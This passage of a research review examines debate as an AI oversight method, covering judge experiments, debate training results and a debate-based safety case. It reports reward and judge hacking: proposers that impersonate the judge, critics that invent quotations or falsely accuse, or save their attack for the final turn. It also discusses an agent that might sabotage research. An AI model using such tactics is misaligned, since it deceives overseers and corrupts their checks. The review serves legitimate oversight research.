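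Faulty answer keys can distort such comparisons too. In an earlier trial on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to errors in the tasks and their tests. One task asked for a series of dates including both end dates, which makes ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but its test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge rightly approved, but the programs failed the test and the judge's decision was scored as wrong. An automated review found problems in 57% of the tasks.

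### People judging unfamiliar and disputed claims

Most people can't test a claim about nuclear fusion the way a judge can test a program by running it on a new input. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debates about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. For example, one debater argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other argued that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 participants each chose between two claims before and after reading the arguments.

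| What participants did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.56% | 58.43% | 1.0 |

The p-values are corrected for the number of tests, which makes each test stricter. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people and that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the p-value of 1.0 for related questions gives no support to the second conclusion. They point out that the groups in the first and last rows finished with nearly the same accuracy, but the margin of error on that difference runs from −15 to 13 points, so a large loss of benefit is possible.

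The improvement in the first row also calls for some caution, because that group started with unusually few right answers. If its members had learned nothing and guessed again, about half would have been right. After the arguments, the debate group was nine percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Accuracy also rose in another group, which read debates before holding a discussion, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but this increase wasn't statistically significant after correction either.

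Participants who had read debates were right more often when they were more confident. Overall, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of those who reported at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of the judgements met that threshold, a smaller share than in the experiment by Khan and colleagues on hidden stories.

People may be harder to persuade when they already hold strong views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and participants could question them over three rounds.

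| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was significant for mainstream judges but not for sceptics, whom consultancy also helped. Consultancy's main danger was that it could talk judges out of correct beliefs. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges who had started out right gave in about half the time.

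As in the hidden-story experiments, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer about half the time. The reported results imply that judges were right 84% of the time with a truthful consultant and 37% with an untruthful one. If judges behaved the same way when consultants were truthful more often, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy with about 70% of consultants truthful, and would exceed it with a higher share.

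Two features of the study may have favoured debate. For the debates, Rahman and colleagues chose 51 judges who had already completed the consultancy sessions and had engaged thoughtfully. These judges therefore had practice, although they started only slightly more accurate. The debaters and consultants also had a collection of web sources, some reliable and some not, that the judges couldn't open. In that respect the study resembles the experiments with hidden evidence.

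### Models judging the same kind of claim

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. These usually knew the answer already, as the table shows.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

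Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma ended up scoring about the same as guessing, so the arguments had removed the benefit of what it knew. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

To create more room for improvement, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Debate helped some of these judges and not others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told these judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the reasons were strong enough. A model may therefore have scored low because it was following its instructions, not because the debate failed to convince it.

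Rahman and colleagues had more success with personas. After debate, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of claims correctly in its default form. It judged 78.5% correctly when it imitated a human participant and both it and the debaters had that person's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. Nobody has explained why the model judged better with a persona than it did by default, or why it judged better than the people it imitated.

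### Panels of judges

If individual judges make different mistakes, a panel might correct them. Carro and colleagues regrouped their human participants into small panels and counted votes. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Votes weighted by each judge's confidence were right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% after. These are the largest gains in the study, but most of the improvement came from the debate. Individuals in largely the same data were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so a majority vote added about one percentage point and a confidence-weighted vote added about four.

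The human judges didn't become more accurate by talking among themselves. Their accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after it. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, but chance could explain that increase.

AI judges on panels conformed to one another, as models also do in discussions without a judge. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time and those in the majority 5.1%. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the judges didn't have to agree, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it more often (25.8%) than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). Larger panels were no more accurate than small ones, as one would expect if copies of a model make the same mistakes.

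Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven identical judges. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personalities, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

### Asking the experts to agree

A weak judge may struggle with debate because it has to choose between two arguments it can't follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the two experts to try to resolve their disagreement. In each of up to five turns, an expert identifies the point the disagreement depends on, reconsiders it, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other expert's. The judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

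One experiment used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
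| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger expert | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges did far better with debate than with no help, mostly because debate narrowed the question to two answers. A judge that picked one of the experts' answers at random would be right half the time, and these judges did about as well, so they learned almost nothing from the debates about which expert to believe.

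Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of twelve comparisons, but on average it did slightly worse than always trusting the stronger expert. The judge contributed very little, because the experts reached agreement at least 96% of the time and the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The procedure is therefore close to the discussions among models described earlier.

This explains why it helped the weakest judges most, since they lose little by giving up a decision they can't make. It beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges in a comparison that used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, but lost by about three points for stronger judges, who could learn something from the opposing arguments.

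The method loses its protection when the experts agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed on wrong answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Judges were right about 38% of the time after the models' cooperative exchanges and about 57% of the time after reading the models' independent cases. The method also assumes that both experts are honestly looking for the truth, whereas debate is meant for an overseer who can't assume this.

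### Why the results conflict

Some judges had more room to improve than others. The human participants started with accuracy close to chance, while most of the commercial models in the study by Carro and colleagues could already answer at least 85% of the questions correctly. The critic-judge gap and the loss of benefit when Elasky and colleagues upgraded their judge both fit this pattern, since a judge that is nearly always right can gain little from help.

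Whether debaters must disagree probably also matters. When researchers assign them opposite answers, the judge hears a polished case against the right answer in every debate, even on questions it would have got right alone. The critic in the larger Qwen pair could agree with the proposer, and it objected to a right answer in only 3.5% of cases. This difference may explain why Elasky and colleagues found clear gains where Kenton and colleagues had found few. But Elasky and colleagues also used much stronger models and different tasks, and neither study tested the same judges with both an opponent who had to disagree and a critic who could agree.

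Tasks differ in what the judge can verify. When a critic suggests a counterexample to a program, the judge can easily test it. In the experiments on science and COVID-19, the judge had the full question but often lacked the facts, and had to decide whom to believe. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. If they are right, the gains among their human judges resemble the hidden-story results more than the programming results.

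They also suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge, because very weak judges can't follow the arguments and very strong ones don't need them. Human judges fit this pattern poorly, since they improved even though the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest.

Other conflicting results have no good explanation so far. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with almost the same accuracy and read the same debates, but one gained about six points and the other lost about six. Qwen2.5-7B did 19 points better with debate than with consultancy when it judged claims about COVID-19. But when researchers assigned beliefs to the models judging the claims about technology, it was the only one that became significantly less accurate after debate. The debaters in the COVID-19 study had sources to cite, which may have made their claims easier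 to compare, but nobody has tested whether that explains the different results.

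## Training experiments: whether models rewarded for winning debates give better answers

A judge's occasional mistakes matter less in training than in the experiments above, because the debaters learn from thousands of verdicts and the judge only has to reward right answers more than wrong ones on average. But training teaches debaters to exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently. Training experiments can show which effect is stronger, and whether the proposer's answers improve.

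### One training step

For each problem, the proposer writes a solution, the critic attacks it, and the judge's votes determine how a reward of 1 is split between the proposer and critic. A common training method has the model write several solutions to the same problem and compares their rewards. If four solutions earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the first two more likely, especially the first, and the other two less likely. The critic can be trained similarly by comparing several critiques of the same solution.

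The method compares rewards, so the proposer can still learn from a judge that is far too harsh. If a persuasive critic halves every reward, the four solutions earn 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, and the same two still score highest. In the earlier illustration of the proposer's incentives, right answers also kept a small advantage when the judge rejected 70% of them. But the proposer learns nothing from the comparison if every solution earns the same reward.

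In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both proposer and critic at the same time. For each problem, they picked one turn of the debate at random. The model wrote any earlier turns once, then wrote several versions of the chosen turn, each of which led to its own verdict. Only the chosen turn was used to update the model, so about half of each batch trained it as proposer and half as critic.

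### Early training on hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters defended assigned answers without seeing each other's arguments, and they learned to win more often. Anthropic also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%. The averages cover the same mix of debaters at each stage, so the rise came from training the judge. Stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate.

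In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while they trained a small Llama model to debate questions about stories the judge could not see. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training consultants, which argue for an answer without an opponent, did not produce a similar gain. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much text, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

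Rebuttals seemed to contribute little. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading arguments by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. One-turn debates, which left no room for a reply, worked as well as two-turn debates.

Both experiments assigned the debaters their answers, so neither could show whether the debaters would give better ones. Guan and Hou's later training on prover-estimator debate also left that question open.

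### Two points at the peak

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

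They compared RLAIF with two forms of debate, one with only a critique and one with a critique and a rebuttal. They used a separate run on the known answers as a ceiling. The table shows each main method's highest accuracy on the test problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (RLAIF) | 72.63% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 74.74% |
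| Known correct answers | 77.30% |

Debate reached 74.74% accuracy, 2.11 percentage points above RLAIF's 72.63%. Using the known answers gave 77.30%, 4.67 points above RLAIF, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and the known answers. Debate's gain over RLAIF amounts to about two more correct answers per hundred problems. RLAIF had already raised accuracy by about six points from where the proposer started.

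The 45% is also rough, because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of the reported range, debate would have closed 66% of the gap. If it were higher than estimated, the share would be less than 45%.

Kenton and colleagues pool three RLAIF runs and four debate runs with different settings, and calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

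### Accuracy after the peak

The difference between the two methods grew as training continued. Under RLAIF, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy under debate levelled off near its peak.

The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measure it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Then

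MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of 0. If 60 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 54 of them along with 12 of the 40 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.62. If it still accepts 54 right answers but also accepts 24 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.35, and with 36 wrong ones it falls to 0. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily under reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

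This sustained accuracy matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because the researchers needed the answer key to find the peak. An overseer without a key wouldn't know when to stop training, and a method that stays accurate avoids most of the harm from training for too long.

But slower training may explain part of the delay in judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. So the proposer had probably changed less than under RLAIF after the same number of steps. Slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

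Some evidence suggests that debate training had stabilized. The researchers paired proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training and compared how often they won. The proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the cycle Irving and colleagues described, in which debaters forget how to expose lies.

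Under RLAIF, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judge hacking is easier to generalise than mathematics, since a trick like this works on almost any problem while a mathematical technique works only on some. The debate-trained proposer didn't learn the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

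### The critic hacks the judge too

Kenton and colleagues report that in early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. The judge was biased towards long arguments, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. All three limits gave similar results. But a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error, so the limit could also protect some wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players.

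Even within the limit, the critic used bold text and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it earned a reward only when the judge voted against the proposer.

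Kenton and colleagues can tolerate this behaviour because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. They want the critic to argue as hard as a lawyer would, whatever the merits of the case. Training against such a critic may improve the proposer, but an overseer couldn't rely on the resulting debate to decide whether to accept an answer.

Rewards also overrode the proposer's instructions. When prompted to give wrong answers, it did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction, but training brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak. Debate again maintained accuracy better than RLAIF. This is a mild test of misalignment, since a prompt is easier to override than a learned habit.

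A further experiment suggests that the critic's knowledge wasn't the main limit. The researchers kept the proposer fixed and used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The two rewards aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that a critic can recognise an error and still fail to convince the judge. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge may change its verdict too rarely.

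### When a rebuttal helps

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. RLAIF training led to reward hacking faster with this judge than with the standard one. Debate with a critique did better than RLAIF, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal did best. With the rebuttal, the proposer trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and only a critique.

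With the standard judge, a single critique was already enough to maintain performance, and adding the rebuttal brought no advantage. This makes sense if the rebuttal mainly supplies reasoning that the judge can't do itself.

The arguments were better only in some ways. When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to mathematical details after reading both sides.

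Other changes to the procedure were less successful. The judge became easier to hack when it chose between two solutions, and the proposer became less accurate when it had to number its steps. Debates that allowed draws or used a fixed critic did about as well as RLAIF or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

### A better proposer and a worse judge

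Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the proposer improved while judge hacking got worse. That experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens to leave it more room to improve.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, debate produced a more accurate proposer than RLAIF did, but a less accurate one than training on the known answers. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the methods gave similar results. That judge was nearly always right before training, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments. These comparisons come from one run of each method.

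The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge rejected more and more correct answers, yet the proposer kept improving. This was presumably because correct solutions still received slightly higher rewards than wrong ones, which is enough when training compares solutions with each other.

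Here the two claims about debate come apart, because the proposer's answers improved while the judge's verdicts became less reliable.

### Selecting the best of many answers

Training runs are expensive and have many settings, so it is hard to tell which part of a debate produces a gain. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this with best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The model does not change, but increasing N has an effect similar to stronger training because it favours whatever the judge rewards.

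The team collected 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, so it could calculate the effect of selection without generating more text. If the judge's ranking places a solution r-th from the bottom of the 50, best-of-10 selects it with probability (r/50)¹⁰ − ((r − 1)/50)¹⁰. The solution that the judge likes most has an 18% chance, compared with 2% under random selection, and one in the middle has a 0.03% chance. To imitate training the critic, the team favoured the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion of each solution.

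The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the judge was a smaller Qwen model that answered in one word. The main study used 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and Lean proofs. In attempts made before the questions were selected, Claude solved each one more than 5% and at most 60% of the time.

Selecting solutions with the judge alone lowered accuracy on the programming questions, even as the judge's approval rose. It raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, and on programming and proofs it reduced the damage from judge hacking. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and grid puzzles but made results worse on proofs.

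Debates contain more text than single solutions, so the team also gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on proofs.

Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference to accuracy on average. The effect varied by question and seemed to depend mostly on whether the critic could work out a counterexample. One wrong program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. For a network of two end points joined to a centre, the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 and so found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique calculated 4, which contradicted the formula, and the judge put the chance at zero.

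The correct average is 5, because the first step reaches one end point and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average. The second critique was therefore right that the program failed, but its own calculation was also wrong. A judge that answers in one word cannot check such a calculation in writing. On another question, even the strongest critic couldn't produce a working counterexample, and selecting the most persuasive critiques lowered accuracy.

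A follow-up analysis in the comments on the study separated the effects of two ways of using many critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's score rather than from finding more damaging critiques.

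### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was enough, while Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. The table compares the set-ups.

| | Gemini training | Qwen training | Claude best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | Programming, grid puzzles, proofs |
| Success before training or selection | Just under 67% | High, before the limit on reasoning | More than 5%, at most 60% |
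| Judge | Smaller Gemini model | Llama 3.1 8B or the debaters' model | Smaller Qwen model |
| Private reasoning by debaters | Yes | Up to 768 tokens | None |
| Length of critiques | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Adapting the critic | Necessary, according to preliminary tests | Produced spurious attacks | No clear effect |

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the experiments put different amounts of pressure on the proposer. Best-of-N selects among answers to each question separately, so it can't teach the proposer a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. Training can, and it can also teach the proposer to avoid whatever a fixed critic notices, while a critic that is also being trained has a chance to respond. Arcadia Alignment also points out that its questions may have been too easy, or its selection too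 weak, for a stronger critic to matter. Its estimates became noisier as selection increased, so it can't rule out a small benefit.

Critique length probably explains some of the difference between the two training experiments. The Qwen critic could write several times as much as the Gemini critic, and Kenton and colleagues found that their critic dominated when its length was not limited. But the experiments also used different models, judges and problems, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

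### The quality of the judge

Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to be worst when the judge is weaker than the model it rewards. In October 2026, Wang tested whether the extent and speed of hacking depend on the gap between the model and the judge or on the judge's own quality. The experiment used 12 pairings of a model and a judge, without a critic, and the same small models and school arithmetic described earlier.

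Wang measured a judge's initial quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The depth of hacking was the share of wrong answers the judge later accepted, among those it would have rejected at first. For example, if a judge accepts 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% later, the depth is (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about 37%.

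Judges with higher AUC were hacked less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and hacking depth. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. Larger judges were hacked less than smaller ones in the same model family. Across families, size alone predicted hacking depth poorly, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had depths between 37% and 85%.

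The evidence on how quickly hacking develops is less clear. Hacking reached a depth of 50% after about 26 steps in one pairing and 90 in another, even though the judge had a larger advantage over the model in the first. The judge in the second pairing was better in absolute terms. This comparison is evidence against the judge's advantage determining the speed, but 12 pairings are too few to tell whether speed depends on that advantage or on the judge's absolute ability. The judge was at least as large as the model in all but one pairing, so the results provide little evidence about judges that are far weaker than the model.

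Wang's results suggest that designers of debate systems should measure how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones after reading a critique. Weakening the judge also sped up hacking in the Gemini experiment. A critic could slow hacking by making the judge more discerning, or speed it up by pointing out flaws that aren't real.

### New ability or greater reliability

Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. After 50 steps of training against a judge, the accuracy of one of Wang's models rose by 23 points on randomly sampled answers. The accuracy of its single most likely answer rose by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Training had mostly made the model give its most likely answer more often.

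Researchers look for new abilities by comparing the original and trained models on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Suppose the original model solves half of a set of problems 40% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Its single-attempt accuracy is 21%, and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 0.1%, the model becomes more useful when it has one attempt, with accuracy rising to 40%, but its pass@256 falls to about 61% because it now rarely solves the harder problems.

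Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained on known correct answers solved more problems than the original models when both had few attempts, but fewer when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The original models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could.

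Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard arithmetic problems, and for 24 of them the original model had produced at least one sound solution. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one did enable it to solve more problems, presumably because the solutions contained methods it lacked.

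#### Replies to the many-attempts result

This limit may not be inherent in reinforcement learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes it to excessive training on problems that the model can already solve. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, above the original model's level.

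A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Some solutions that seem new could therefore appear without any training. The rise in pass@256 over a whole test is stronger evidence, because it includes every problem, not just those the model failed earlier.

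*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the reward. When every attempt at a problem fails, ordinary training has no successful solution to reinforce, so the model learns least from the problems where it most needs a new method. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this limit. Zhai and colleagues, who found that training enabled a model to solve some linked searches it previously could not, think this is possible only if the original model already uses the necessary strategies occasionally.

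The newest results mostly suggest that training makes models more reliable. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the gains into finishing within the length limit, getting answers right more consistently and solving new problems, and finds that few come from solving new problems. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a model's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points, about as much as debate gained over RLAIF, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

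#### What this means for debate training

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a debate-trained model gets many attempts at each question. Kenton and colleagues report accuracy, rewards and the judge's MCC. These measures don't distinguish a proposer that learned to solve new problems from one that became more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Their proposer overtook the judge after little training, which they attribute to latent ability. Arcadia Alignment's method can't create an ability because it only selects among answers Claude has already given.

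*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that models answered more accurately alone after training on the majority answers from their discussions. The simplest explanation is that the models became more reliable, because rewarding the majority answer favours solutions that are already common. It remains uncertain whether they also learned to answer questions they could not answer before.

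A direct test would compare the original model with the models trained using RLAIF, debate or known answers. Each model would get the same large number of attempts at new problems, with the same length limit. The original model would also need a second set of attempts, to show how many of the problems it failed in the first set it can solve by chance.

The most interesting cases would be problems that the original model never solves. If the model writes eight wrong solutions, training on known answers gives all eight a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. A judge that has read critiques will probably give them different rewards. If it penalises basic errors more than subtle ones, training favours the solutions that were closest to correct, and over many steps this could build an ability that the model lacked. But the same rewards also favour a solution whose error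 is merely hard to explain in 100 words.

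## From experimental results to trust in answers nobody can check

Researchers need known answers to score a debate experiment, but an overseer would use debate on questions whose answers aren't known. Relying on debate for those questions means assuming that the proposer, critic and judge will perform about as well as they did on the test questions. This assumption matters because, with the same judge, an accepted answer can be 92% or 43% likely to be right, depending on how often the proposer is right.

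The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears on part of this assumption. They compared the reward a proposer earned on its training problems with the reward it earned on new ones. The gap was smaller when a judge assigned the rewards than when the rewards were based on the known answers. But the researchers had split one collection of mathematics problems at random, so the new problems were of the same kind as the old. They think people most need debate for tasks such as open-ended research and summaries of long coding sessions, which are very different from competition mathematics.

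Researchers can get closer to the case where nobody can check the answer by using questions that experts can check but the judge can't, an arrangement called sandwiching. But some questions will be too hard for the experts to check as well. To trust answers to those questions, an overseer needs an argument that the experimental results still apply, with evidence for each step.

### A safety case built on debate

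Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, worked out what such an argument would have to contain if it relied on debate training.

Buhl and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks. They then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent is only slightly more capable than people, and they exclude questions that involve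 value judgements.

The argument holds only if the debate game rewards correct answers, training brings the debaters close to the best possible play, the agent stays as accurate in use as it was in training, and the remaining errors are tolerable.

#### The game rewards correct answers

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which would list every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge rule on every line of the dispute. Running M would take far too much work. The premise holds if debate gives nearly the same answers as M and M's answers are mostly true.

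A mathematical proof could support the first half. Obfuscated arguments would defeat it, because M would expose the faulty step and a real debate might not. Instability would also defeat it, because training only gets close to the best play. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know what evidence would show that the relevant questions are stable. Their protocol should return no answer when a question is unstable, which is safe but would make the protocol useless if it happened often.

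The safety case needs a proof that debaters are mostly correct in every near-optimal outcome. Theorems about debate often prove the weaker claim that honesty is always a winning strategy. Some dishonest strategy could still win just as often, and training could then settle on either one.

The second half, that M's answers are mostly true, is harder to support. Some truths, like the experienced physicist's hunch, may have no step-by-step justification, which would make debate less useful. It would be more dangerous if some falsehoods had a justification that passed every check. A debater might shift the meaning of a term between subclaims, as in the iceberg debate. Buhl and colleagues use prover-estimator debate as their example, and it doesn't include cross-examination to catch this.

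M also depends on its judges. Researchers could use trial debates in mathematics to measure how often people's verdicts match the known answers, though people may err differently on other subjects. Where there are no known answers, researchers can look only for biases they have already thought of. Training also requires far more verdicts than people can give, so a model that imitates the judges gives most of them. That adds a second source of error, because the model may imitate the judges badly or even misrepresent them on purpose.

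#### Training reaches near-optimal play

Supporting this premise requires a proof that debaters of a realistic size can play nearly optimally, and evidence that training has produced two debaters that do. Part of that evidence is that the debaters have stopped improving, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

But debaters can stop improving because no small change helps them, even though a very different strategy would win. One check is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator. If the prover's reward then falls substantially, the estimator had not been using its best strategy. A small fall is weaker evidence that it had, since the extra training may also have got stuck. Theoretical support is limited, as Buhl and colleagues cite a result that computers can quickly solve certain games whose strategies fit in a table, but point out that debate between language models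 isn't such a game.

A model might also avoid trying strategies that training would reward, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out.

#### Accuracy carries over to use

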